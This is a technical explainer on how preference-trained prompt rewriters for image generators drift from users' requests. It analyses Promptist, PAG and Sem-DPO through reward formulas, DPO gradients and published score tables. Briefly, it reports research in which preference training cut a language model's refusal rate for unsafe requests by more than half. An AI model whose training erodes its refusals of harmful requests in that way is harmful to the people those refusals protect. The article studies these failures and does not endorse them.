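# How preference-trained prompt rewriters drift from the user's request, and how to detect it

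## Prompt rewriters, preference training and what counts as drift

A prompt rewriter is a language model that replaces the text a user typed for an image generator with a new, usually longer text. OpenAI tells developers in its *Image generation* guide that the language model handling a request will revise their prompt automatically. In the guide's example, the request is for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and makes both animals "cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style", which the request didn't ask for.

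Semantic drift is a change of meaning between the original prompt and the rewrite. It is mainly a concern with rewriters trained to raise a score, since a rewrite can score highly even when the resulting picture shows something other than what the user requested. *Sem-DPO* (Mohamed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines drift and proposes a training method to reduce it.

### Why image systems rewrite prompts

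Most people type a few words, while many current image models do best on a paragraph, largely because of how developers train them. A vision-language model (one that takes in pictures as well as text) writes a long caption for each training image, so short requests look unlike anything in the training data. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an open image model on different mixes of long and short captions and tested each on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts. The version trained only on long captions scored 0.17. When a small language model expanded each prompt into a descriptive paragraph, the score rose to 0.73. Repeating each original prompt twelve times raised the score from 0.17 to 0.49 without adding information, so part of what a rewriter contributes is length. The version trained only on short captions scored 0.47 on the original prompts and 0.60 on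 the rewritten ones, so long captions plus a rewriter gave the better result.

The practice is older than this, though. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) used Stable Diffusion, an early open image model with a fairly small text encoder, when experienced users were appending artist names and other style words to their prompts by hand. A short request always omits visual details that a picture has to include. *Prune to Expand* (Wu, Sun and Ma, 2026) describes the rewriter's job as supplying those details while keeping the user's intent.

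In each round of training, the rewriter turns the original prompt, x, into a rewrite, y, and the image model draws a picture from y. A scorer gives the picture a number, which the training algorithm uses to make rewrites like y more or less probable. After training, only the rewriter and the image model are used, and a user who looks only at the picture does not see y.

Whether a scorer can detect drift depends on which text it receives with the picture. Suppose the original prompt x asks for two apples and the rewrite y asks for three. A picture of three apples matches y perfectly, and only a comparison with x exposes the mistake. In *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025) define the task so that the picture is generated from the rewrite, the reward compares it with the original prompt, and the search covers only rewrites that preserve the original's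 meaning. The last condition is the hard one, because a scorer supplies a number to maximise, but nobody has a list of all the prompts that preserve a given meaning. To enforce it, Kim and colleagues instruct the language model to preserve the meaning.

### How a scorer turns a picture into a number

Many of these scores use embeddings. A frozen encoder, a pretrained model that isn't updated during training, turns a text or an image into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Items with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

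CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption land near each other in a shared space. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between a picture and a text in that space. When evaluating a rewriter, the text should be the original prompt, which is what Hao and colleagues always used. In their experience, a score of only about 0.26 already meant that the image was sufficiently relevant.

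Developers train preference scorers on human choices between images to predict which image people will like. The common ones are ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Their scores reflect more than how well an image matches the text. Kim and colleagues describe ImageReward as also covering the realism of the objects and the absence of harmful content. Because all of this is combined into a single number, an attractive image with the wrong number of apples can outscore a duller one that gets the number right.

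### Copying examples, then chasing scores

Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect short prompts, each paired with a good long rewrite, and train the rewriter to produce the rewrite from the short prompt. The loss is the negative log-probability that the rewriter assigns to the example rewrite, averaged over the pairs.

Good long texts are easy to find, but matching short requests are not, so several teams derive the short requests from the long texts. Hao and colleagues took elaborate prompts from a public gallery and, among other methods, removed the style words to get a plausible user input. Wu and colleagues had a model turn detailed image captions into short, user-like prompts. In the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent production system, a pipeline degrades detailed annotations into colloquial requests, and the rewriter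 learns to infer lighting, materials and style from them. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) instead starts with short prompts and uses a stronger proprietary model to write the long versions.

Working backwards from captions can teach a rewriter to invent details. For example, a photograph's caption might read "two red apples on a chipped blue plate beside a linen napkin, lit from the left". The caption is shortened to "two red apples on a plate", and the model is trained to recover the original. Nothing in the short text indicates a napkin, so the model has to make one up to reproduce the caption.

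Wu and colleagues suspected that much of this detail was wasted as training material. They built two sets of 10,000 pairs. In one, the long captions produced pictures that scored 3.20 points higher on HPS v2 than the short prompts did; in the other, the advantage was 0.13. Rewriters trained on the two sets scored almost the same, at 27.27 and 27.13. They then deleted loosely related detail from the captions of the first set before training. The result fell to 26.46 when a language model cut freely, and rose to 27.59 when they accepted only cuts that barely lowered the picture's score. So some of the extra detail is unnecessary and some of it helps, at least as measured by a preference scorer. Either way, a rewriter can already tend to add detail before the next stage begins.

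The next stage uses scores. In reinforcement learning the rewriter produces rewrites of its own, a reward model scores the results, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring rewrites more probable. The rewriter in *PromptEnhancer* goes through SFT and then through this, with a reward model that assesses pictures on 24 specific points. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective for training language models on a learned reward as:

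maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the rewriter being trained, with adjustable parameters θ, rewrites prompt x as y. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the rewriter, normally taken straight after SFT. The reward is r(x, y), and E averages it over prompts and the rewrites that π_θ produces for them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over those rewrites. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized.

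Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither reason concerns fidelity to x. The penalty discourages the rewriter from moving away from its own earlier version, so if that version put napkins in every picture, a rewriter that keeps doing so at the same rate incurs no penalty for it.

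### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating new text during training. It starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each rewrite by a factor that grows with the reward. If one rewrite's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds against the other go up by a factor of e, about 2.7. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible text, which takes far too much computation, so the formula is hard to use directly.

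Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). They then used the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that mentions only the two models:

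L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The chosen rewrite is y_w (the winner) and the rejected one is y_l (the loser). E now averages over a fixed collection of triples (x, y_w, y_l). The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other symbols mean the same as before.

At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen rewrite and halves that of the rejected one, the logarithms become 0.693 and −0.693. With β = 0.1, the argument of σ is 0.139, σ is 0.535, and the loss drops to 0.626. The loss depends only on the ratios, so doubling the probability of a chosen rewrite lowers it by the same amount whether that rewrite was initially very improbable or common.

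In the original scheme, people choose y_w, but for a prompt rewriter a preference scorer can replace them. The SFT model writes several candidates for the same x, the image model draws each one, and the scores determine which candidate becomes y_w. Mohamed and colleagues prepared their training pairs this way. The KL constraint still applies, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as acting implicitly through the reference model. But no term in the loss compares the meaning of y_w with the meaning of x. If "three red apples on a plate" gives the prettier picture and the scorer doesn't penalize the extra apple enough, training makes three apples more likely.

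### Contradictions, additions and the formal definition

Mohamed and colleagues define drift as a distance between two texts. A frozen encoder e turns the original prompt and the rewrite into vectors, and the drift is their cosine distance:

d(x, y) = 1 − cos( e(x), e(y) )

Drift is significant when d(x, y) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold that the person applying the definition must choose. For example, suppose a toy two-dimensional encoder maps x to (1, 0) and y to (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. This rewrite has drifted significantly if τ is 0.15, but not if τ is 0.3.

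Unlike the CLIP score, this definition of semantic drift does not involve the image. *ODC* (2026), which presents a method for correcting images during generation, uses "semantic drift" to mean that the image fails to match its prompt. That can happen even in a system without a rewriter.

A single distance doesn't show what kind of change took place. Suppose a user asks for "two red apples on a plate". A faithful rewrite might be "a plate holding exactly two apples, both of them red", which is longer and clearer but asks for the same thing. "Three red apples on a plate" is a contradiction because it reverses something the user stated. A rewrite that omits the plate also counts as a contradiction. "Two red apples on a white plate beside a silver knife, in soft morning light" keeps every word of the request, but the knife, the plate's colour and the time of day are unrequested additions. All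 three rewrites will probably have some nonzero distance from the original, and the formula doesn't guarantee that changing the number of apples moves the vector further than adding scenery does.

Nearly everyone counts contradictions as drift. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) lists what a rewrite must preserve: the things in the scene and how many there are, their attributes, their relations and actions, the setting, any wording that should appear in the picture, the style, and whatever the user asked to exclude. Kim and colleagues wrote rules for a language model that judges whether a rewrite has drifted. The rules allow a rewrite to drop the word "two" as long as it does not imply some other number, so "red apples on a plate" would pass.

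The sources disagree about whether additions count as drift. Under the same rules from Kim and colleagues, compatible extra details of style or appearance are not drift, so the knife and the morning light would not count. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do count such details in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*. In their example, a user asks for "four brown monkeys", the image model draws three, and a critic model revises the prompt to fix the count. The revised prompt asks for four monkeys but adds that they are "sitting together on a mossy log, lit by warm, golden sunset light". Li and colleagues call the log and the sunset rewrite drift, although neither contradicts the request. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on another image system, also criticizes rewriters whose redundant or hallucinated details drift from the user's intent, and says a rewriter should translate that intent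 rather than enhance the prompt.

The case for a lenient definition of drift is that requests are incomplete. A request for two apples on a plate leaves out the lighting and the plate's colour, and if the rewriter doesn't choose them, the image model will. Filling in such details is the rewriter's job, so it shouldn't all count as drift. The case for a strict definition is that a trained rewriter can make the same choices every time. Adding a sunset once is a reasonable guess about an unstated preference, but if the rewriter adds one to most pictures, whatever people ask for, the sunsets reflect its training rather than users' preferences.

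It helps to separate details that every picture must have, such as lighting, from details it can do without, such as a knife in a picture of apples. One of the rewriting instructions in *PromptSMC* (2026), a method that has language models vary a prompt during image generation, draws a similar line. It allows the rewriter to change the wording and the photographic presentation, but not to add objects or attributes. Another instruction in the same work calls for a more detailed and descriptive prompt that keeps "the original intent". The first instruction would rule out the silver knife and the white plate, while the second lets the rewriter judge whether they fit what the user had in mind.

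## Promptist, a rewriter rewarded for beauty and relevance

Promptist is a prompt rewriter that Hao and colleagues built at Microsoft Research in 2022 for Stable Diffusion v1.4. That image model is long out of date, but Microsoft's model catalogue still has a *Promptist* entry, last updated in July 2025. Promptist is a useful early case because its reward includes a term meant to keep the picture relevant to the request, and the published figures are detailed enough to check how well that term worked.

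### Four inputs for every gallery prompt

Hao and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For the SFT stage, they collected 90,000 prompts from Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated pictures and their prompts. Most of these prompts state the main content first and then list style modifiers, such as artists' names. The team derived four plausible user inputs from each prompt. The first was the main content alone, and the second kept some of the modifiers after random deletion or shuffling. An OpenAI model wrote the third by rephrasing the main content and the fourth by rephrasing the whole prompt. The team then trained GPT-2 on the resulting 360,000 pairs to produce the gallery prompt from any of its four inputs.

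The example answer therefore ends in a string of style words however the user phrases the request. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that most of the gallery prompts name an artist, so they tend to produce artwork rather than realistic photographs, and that portraits are overrepresented. The rewriter had these biases before it received any reward.

The second stage used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model. It needs inputs but no example answers. The team used 600,000 user prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion prompts, 600,000 captions from the COCO image dataset, and 40,000 labels from ImageNet-21k, many of them only a word or two long. For each input, the rewriter produced several candidates, and the training procedure picked one at random. Stable Diffusion generated three images from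 it, and their average reward determined the update.

### A relevance reward with a ceiling

The reward has three parts:

R(x, y) = f_aes(x, y) + f_rel(x, y) − 0.2 · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

The first part of the reward, f_aes, is the aesthetic score of a picture drawn from the rewrite minus the score of a picture drawn from the original prompt. The scorer is a linear formula, fitted to human ratings of how good images look, that takes a frozen CLIP model's embedding of the picture as input. It receives no text, so it can't measure whether the picture shows what the user wanted. The last part is the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.2. Hao and colleagues added it to guard against over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a score after the score has stopped tracking quality.

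That leaves the middle term as the only one that compares the picture with the request:

f_rel(x, y) = min( 20 · CLIP(x, picture) − 5.6, 0 )

The expression 20 · CLIP − 5.6 reaches zero at a CLIP score of 0.28, and the min function keeps the relevance term at zero for any higher score. A picture that scores 0.35 against the original prompt therefore gets no more for relevance than one that scores 0.28. Suppose a user asks for two apples, and a picture with two apples scores 0.31 while one with three scores 0.29. Both get a relevance term of zero, so the picture with the higher aesthetic score gets the higher reward.

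Below 0.28, each drop of 0.01 in CLIP score lowers the reward by 0.2. At 0.26 the penalty is 0.4, which a rewrite can offset by raising the aesthetic score by 0.4. This is close to what Hao and colleagues intended, since they wanted to encourage prettier pictures once relevance was good enough, which they took to be a score of about 0.26. But the reward also lets the rewriter trade relevance for beauty at the same rate anywhere below 0.28.

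Promptist's reward also encourages the rewriter to change prompts that need no change. A rewrite identical to the original prompt has an expected aesthetic gain of zero, since both pictures come from the same text. Its expected total reward is at most zero, and a CLIP score below 0.28 reduces it. The reward has no term for leaving a good prompt alone. *Boogu-Image-0.1*, by contrast, proposes that a good rewriter should leave a prompt essentially unchanged when it is already clear and free of conflicts.

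### Where the relevance went

For held-out DiffusionDB prompts, Hao and colleagues published the aesthetic and CLIP scores in one table and the mean total reward in another. The last column below shows the relevance term, calculated by subtracting the aesthetic gain over the user's input from the total reward. This calculation assumes that both tables describe the same pictures.

| Prompt given to Stable Diffusion | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | Total reward | Implied relevance term |
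|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 5.47 | 0.28 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Prompt engineered by a person | 5.87 | 0.26 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| Rewrite after SFT | 6.15 | 0.25 | −0.01 | −0.69 |
| Rewrite by Promptist | 6.26 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.73 |

Based on mean scores, Promptist raised the aesthetic score by 0.79 and lowered the CLIP score by 0.02, a drop that would reduce the reward by 0.4. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the CLIP score from 0.28 to 0.25, and reinforcement learning then raised it slightly.

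Those are rounded means, though, and the reward is computed for each picture, so a set of pictures can average 0.28 and still be penalized. If two pictures score 0.33 and 0.23, the first gets nothing extra and the second loses 1.0, for an average penalty of 0.5. The same effect appears in the real data for the user inputs. Their mean CLIP score is right at the ceiling, yet they lose 0.30 on average, so many individual pictures must score well below 0.28.

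The last column also casts doubt on the small recovery. Reinforcement learning, the step from SFT to Promptist, raised the total reward by 0.07 and the aesthetic score by 0.11, so the relevance term used in training must have fallen by about 0.04. Rounding can't explain all of that drop. If the mean CLIP score did rise, the rise came from pictures above the ceiling, where a higher score adds nothing to the reward.

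Either way, most of the loss came with SFT, before the model had received any reward. Hand-engineered prompts lost relevance too, which suggests that the style words themselves were largely responsible. A digital painting of a wet roof may score lower against the plain sentence than a photograph would, even if it shows the roof and the rain. A CLIP score alone can't show whether a drop came from the style or from a missing roof.

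The evidence on when relevance fell during training covers only DiffusionDB, whose prompts resemble the SFT data. Reinforcement learning increased the reward much more on COCO captions, where SFT raised it by 0.28 over the user's input and the full procedure raised it by 0.48. The corresponding gains on DiffusionDB were 0.29 and 0.36. Hao and colleagues give no separate relevance scores for COCO, so reinforcement learning may have reduced relevance more there than on DiffusionDB.

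### A wet roof becomes a digital painting

In one published example, the original prompt is "The roof is wet from the rain". Promptist repeats the sentence and adds "intricate, elegant, highly detailed, digital painting, artstation, concept art, smooth, sharp focus, illustration". ArtStation is a website where professional artists show their work, and its name was very common in prompts of that period. For a rabbit in a space suit, Promptist adds "digital Art", ArtStation and the name of the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski. It also adds ArtStation to a prompt for a train on railroad tracks.

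These rewrites keep every word of the original prompts, add only style, and contradict nothing, so they would pass under a lenient definition of drift. But the sentence about the roof reads like a photo caption, and nothing in it suggests concept art. The Lexica prompts explain the choice of a digital painting much better than the request does.

Hao and colleagues also noticed a more serious problem during training: very long rewrites occasionally gave results that were "aesthetically pleasing but misleading", especially when the input was as short as an image label. They were describing drift, and labels were the worst case because nearly everything in a long rewrite of a one-word prompt is invented. To address this, they limited the length of rewrites at each training step to a random maximum between 15 and 75 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the rewriter would explore short rewrites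 as well as long ones.

The limit leaves the rewriter less room to invent details, but it doesn't ensure that the rewrite keeps the prompt's meaning. Fifteen tokens are enough to change a request for a roof into one for a fantasy illustration, or to change two apples to three.

Human raters also judged the pictures and might have caught problems that the scores missed. The team generated two pictures from each original prompt and two from its rewrite, and three annotators ranked the two groups "in preference order". In the caption of the results table, the winners are the pictures that annotators considered "more aesthetically pleasing". Neither description includes whether a picture showed what the user had requested. The annotators generally preferred the pictures from the rewrites, though by a smaller margin when the comparison was with hand-engineered prompts. This is good evidence that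 people liked the pictures, but the claim that the rewrites preserved the user's intentions still depends on the CLIP score and the examples.

### The same suffix for everyone

Other researchers soon reused the recipe with PickScore as the reward. *NeuroPrompts* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 600,000 DiffusionDB prompts and then applied PPO, again with a KL coefficient of 0.2. To make short inputs for the PPO stage, it kept only the text before each prompt's first comma. This works if everything after the comma describes style, but it would cut "two apples, a plate and a knife" to "two apples".

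Promptist's examples repeat the same style words, which raises the question of whether a language model is needed at all. Hao and colleagues tested this by appending fixed groups of popular tags to every prompt. On DiffusionDB, "artstation, highly detailed, elegant" raised the mean reward from −0.30 to 0.00, about level with the SFT model and not far below Promptist's 0.06. On COCO, the same tags reached only −0.24, compared with 0.10 for Promptist. They concluded that a few fixed tags were too unreliable across different kinds of prompt.

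Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, viewed Promptist less favourably. They observed that it mostly generates similar suffixes, so they built a baseline that appends its most frequent suffixes to the user's prompt. They compared this baseline with the SFT model, Promptist's released weights and their own rewriter, PAG, on four sets of prompts. For the fourth set, ChatGPT wrote sentences of about five words, such as "A tree under a sky".

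Each method produced 16 rewrites of every prompt. The reward is the same sum of aesthetics and relevance as before, but Yun and colleagues counted only the best of the 16, which is why the numbers are much higher than in the original tests. To measure diversity, they embedded the 16 rewrites of a prompt with a frozen text encoder and averaged the cosine distance between every pair. Zero would mean that all 16 had the same embedding. Each cell gives the reward and then the diversity:

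| Prompts | SFT | Promptist | Fixed suffixes | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexica | 0.64 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.72 / 0.26 | 0.99 / 0.32 |
| DiffusionDB | 0.58 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.10 | 0.69 / 0.15 | 0.91 / 0.33 |
| COCO | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.65 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.32 |
| ChatGPT | 0.76 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.82 / 0.17 | 0.88 / 0.32 |

On all four sets, reinforcement learning reduced diversity, and the fixed suffixes were more varied than Promptist's rewrites. The suffixes also earned more reward on COCO and the ChatGPT sentences. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier tag experiment, because these suffixes were longer and came from Promptist's own output, and taking the best of 16 favours any method that offers a range of options. Still, the fact that a fixed list beat Promptist on two of the four sets suggests that Promptist wasn't choosing its style words to suit each request.

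The diversity score measures how much rewrites of one prompt differ, so it can't show directly that different prompts receive the same suffix. The evidence for that is Yun and colleagues' reading of the outputs and the success of the fixed list. Low diversity is also not the same as drift, since a rewriter that always returned the original prompt would score zero and be perfectly faithful. The repetition matters because it shows that the additions come from training rather than from the request.

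Diversity fell more sharply with preference scorers. Yun and colleagues retrained Promptist with the same settings on two of them, ImageReward and HPSv2, and tested it on COCO. Diversity fell from 0.14 after SFT to 0.02 with ImageReward and 0.03 with HPSv2. The HPSv2 version also ended with a slightly lower reward than the SFT model, −0.05 against 0.01, perhaps because picking the best of 16 nearly identical rewrites raises the reward very little.

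All this happened despite a KL penalty, but the penalty discouraged divergence from an SFT model that had already learned to append strings of style words.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

PAG stands for Prompt Adaptation with GFlowNets. A GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, learns to produce each possible output with a probability proportional to a target value, instead of hunting for the single best output. Yun and colleagues set the target to

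π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π_ref is the SFT model, r is the sum of the aesthetic and relevance terms, and β is 0.05. This is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, without the constant Z(x). In principle, then, PAG and Promptist pursue the same kind of optimum.

PAG's β is 0.05, a quarter of Promptist's coefficient of 0.2, so its pull towards the SFT model is weaker. An extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a rewrite's odds by about 7.4 at PAG's setting, but only by about 1.6 at Promptist's. The ideal solution for Promptist's settings is therefore more spread out than PAG's, yet the trained Promptist was far narrower. The two systems differ in other ways too, but a penalty that was too weak can't be the whole explanation. Some of the narrowing probably came from the way PPO searched for reward.

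A GFlowNet generates a rewrite one token at a time. A second network estimates the "flow" through each unfinished text, which is the total target value of all the complete rewrites that begin with that text. If the rewrites that continue with one token have a total value of 3 and those that continue with another have a total value of 1, a correctly trained model picks the first token three times as often. The training loss penalises mismatches between these flows and the model's token probabilities.

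The plain version of this method didn't solve the problem. Its diversity was between 0.09 and 0.13 on the four sets, much like Promptist's. Yun and colleagues found that a growing share of the model's neurons became almost inactive during training, and they made three changes, each of which helped. They reset the last layer of the flow network every 2,000 steps, replayed high-reward rewrites more often, and used the SFT model's token-by-token probabilities to give feedback before a rewrite was finished. On COCO, the full system had a reward of 0.88 and a diversity of 0.32. Without replay, reward dropped to 0.30, and without early feedback, diversity dropped to 0.16.

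This variety showed up much less in the images. Yun and colleagues also measured distances between image features, which on COCO were 0.21 for PAG, 0.19 for Promptist and 0.20 for the SFT model.

PAG also keeps the relevance term with its ceiling at 0.28, so its reward provides no stronger incentive than Promptist's to stay with the request. It differs from Promptist by inserting adjectives and detailed descriptions as well as suffixes. Yun and colleagues regard these additions as valuable when the original prompt contains little information, but such prompts also leave room for a rewriter to add things nobody asked for.

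## The Sem-DPO experiment and whether preference training caused the drift

Most of Promptist's loss of relevance occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Mohamed and colleagues are more concerned with the next stage, preference training. They argue that DPO's "token-level regularization leaves semantic inconsistency unchecked", so prompts that win higher preference scores can still move away from what the user meant. They first published this argument in 2025, and the final version appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a language processing conference.

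It follows from the loss formula that nothing in DPO stops a rewriter from drifting, but the stronger claim that preference training causes the drift needs evidence. The Sem-DPO tables can provide some, because they give scores for rewriters after SFT and after DPO.

### The DPO gradient

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the rewriter's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For one triple of original prompt, chosen rewrite and rejected rewrite, let u be the input to the logistic function in the DPO loss. It equals β times the difference between the chosen rewrite's log( π_θ / π_ref ) and the rejected one's.

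The loss for the triple is −log σ(u). Its derivative with respect to u is −(1 − σ(u)), which equals −σ(−u). The reference model doesn't change during training, so its probabilities disappear when we differentiate u with respect to the parameters θ:

∇u = β ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) )

Multiplying the two and averaging over the triples gives the full gradient:

∇L_DPO = −E[ β σ(−u) ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ) ]

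The bracket raises the probability of the chosen rewrite and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−u) sets the size of the update. It starts at 0.5, grows towards 1 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and shrinks towards 0 once the model strongly favours the chosen rewrite. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summariser without this factor, the model produced long strings of the word "when".

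The original prompt x appears only to the right of the bar, as context. The probability the rewriter assigns to y depends on x, but no factor in the gradient gets smaller when the chosen rewrite means something different from x. Suppose the request is for two red apples on a plate. At the start of training, the push towards the scorer's preferred rewrite has a weight of 0.5β, whether that rewrite changes "two" to "three" or "plate" to "dish".

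The phrase "token-level" can mislead here, since it suggests that DPO judges each word separately. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_k log π_θ( y_k | x, y_1, …, y_{k−1} )

DPO uses the total over all the tokens in a rewrite, and one preference label covers the entire rewrite. Suppose a chosen rewrite has 40 tokens, one of which changes "two" to "three" while the other 39 describe the apples and some attractive lighting. Training raises the total for all 40 tokens, including the wrong number, because a single label can't separate the lighting from the error.

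Like the DPO gradient, the SFT gradient has no term for meaning. It is −∇ log π_θ(y | x), averaged over the example rewrites. If the missing term explains drift after DPO, it explains drift after SFT just as well. Meaning can still affect DPO training through the choice of y_w, the preferred rewrite. If the scorer that chooses y_w is sensitive to the original request, the gradient will push towards faithful rewrites even though the formula doesn't measure faithfulness.

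### How DPO can raise the probability of an opposite answer

DPO can cause trouble more directly through likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable during training even though the loss keeps falling. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) documented this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*, which Mohamed and colleagues cite.

This is possible because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If training doubles the probability of the chosen rewrite and halves that of the rejected one, the difference is log 4. If training halves the chosen rewrite's probability and cuts the rejected one's to an eighth, the difference is also log 4, so the loss is the same. In the second case both rewrites have lost probability, which must have gone to other text that the scorer never rated.

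Preference training can make text that means the opposite of the preferred answer more likely. In an experiment with single-word answers, Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to answer "No" rather than "Never" to one prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely.

A toy calculation shows why. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word. For a single-word answer, a DPO step shifts the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose each vector is a single number for agreement, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Choosing "No" over "Never" then shifts the state towards agreement by −1 − (−2) = 1. The score rises by 1 for "Yes", falls by 1 for "No" and falls by 2 for "Never".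 The step has raised "No" relative to "Never", as the training pair required, but it has also raised "Yes" relative to both.

Pairs of similar answers carry the most risk, because whatever the two answers share cancels out in training. The effect also appeared with longer answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data largely prevented the drop.

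A prompt rewriter could plausibly have this problem too. Its training pairs consist of candidates that one SFT model wrote for the same request, and if that model's outputs are as repetitive as Promptist's were, many pairs will be nearly identical. However, Razin and colleagues studied yes-or-no answers and refusals, not image prompts. They showed that DPO can shift a model towards opposite meanings, but whether it did so in Sem-DPO's rewriters has to be checked against the scores.

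### 50,000 inputs and an automatic judge

Mohamed and colleagues built their training pairs from 50,000 inputs. Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated images from the SFT model's candidate prompts in 20 denoising steps, and ImageReward scored the images. Labelling took about 26 hours on one consumer graphics card, and DPO training took about an hour on a data-centre card. The team set β to 0.05, half of Rafailov and colleagues' default, which weakens the constraint keeping the trained model close to the reference model.

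The Sem-DPO paper trains two rewriters, Qwen-1.5B and the older GPT-2, using GPT-2 to allow comparison with earlier systems. It tests them on 200 prompts from each of COCO, DiffusionDB and Lexica, taken from the collection Hao and colleagues assembled for Promptist. Each set of pictures is scored automatically with the CLIP score, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. The paper describes the CLIP score as a comparison with "the input prompt", which presumably means the original prompt, since the score is meant to measure whether the meaning survived.

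In the table below, "original prompt" means that Stable Diffusion received the user's text with no rewriting. Higher is better in every column.

| Test set | Prompt given to the image model | CLIP score | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Original prompt | 0.2599 | 0.2572 | 21.4127 |
| COCO | Qwen, SFT | 0.2359 | 0.2247 | 20.5758 |
| COCO | Qwen, DPO | 0.2559 | 0.2498 | 21.0490 |
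| COCO | GPT-2, SFT | 0.2279 | 0.2200 | 20.3911 |
| COCO | GPT-2, DPO | 0.2403 | 0.2306 | 20.5972 |
| DiffusionDB | Original prompt | 0.2600 | 0.2171 | 19.7258 |
| DiffusionDB | Qwen, SFT | 0.2368 | 0.2140 | 19.5800 |
| DiffusionDB | Qwen, DPO | 0.2476 | 0.2162 | 19.6595 |
| DiffusionDB | GPT-2, SFT | 0.2080 | 0.2035 | 19.2212 |
| DiffusionDB | GPT-2, DPO | 0.2427 | 0.2171 | 19.6598 |
| Lexica | Original prompt | 0.2679 | 0.2224 | 20.0578 |
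| Lexica | Qwen, SFT | 0.2417 | 0.2174 | 20.0973 |
| Lexica | Qwen, DPO | 0.2553 | 0.2232 | 20.1131 |
| Lexica | GPT-2, SFT | 0.2213 | 0.2081 | 19.7741 |
| Lexica | GPT-2, DPO | 0.2417 | 0.2161 | 20.0635 |

### The fall came with SFT

SFT lowered the CLIP score in all six cases, by between 0.023 and 0.052, and DPO then recovered part of the loss each time. The DPO rewriters still score below the original prompts, so comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that DPO caused the drift. With Qwen, DPO recovered 83% of the loss on COCO, 47% on DiffusionDB and 52% on Lexica. With GPT-2, it recovered 39%, 67% and 44% on the same datasets.

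The recovery is much bigger than the slight one that Promptist showed after reinforcement learning.

The tables have no error margins, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be noise. But the remaining gap on COCO between Qwen's DPO version and the original prompts is only 0.0040, which may be noise.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a sense of scale for these CLIP scores by comparing six image models on real users' prompts. Five of the models had mean scores between 0.261 and 0.276. CogView 2, which people ranked far behind the others, scored 0.204. GPT-2's SFT version scored 0.208 on DiffusionDB, so its rewrites lowered the CLIP score about as much as switching to a much weaker image model. The prompts differ between the two studies, so this comparison is only approximate.

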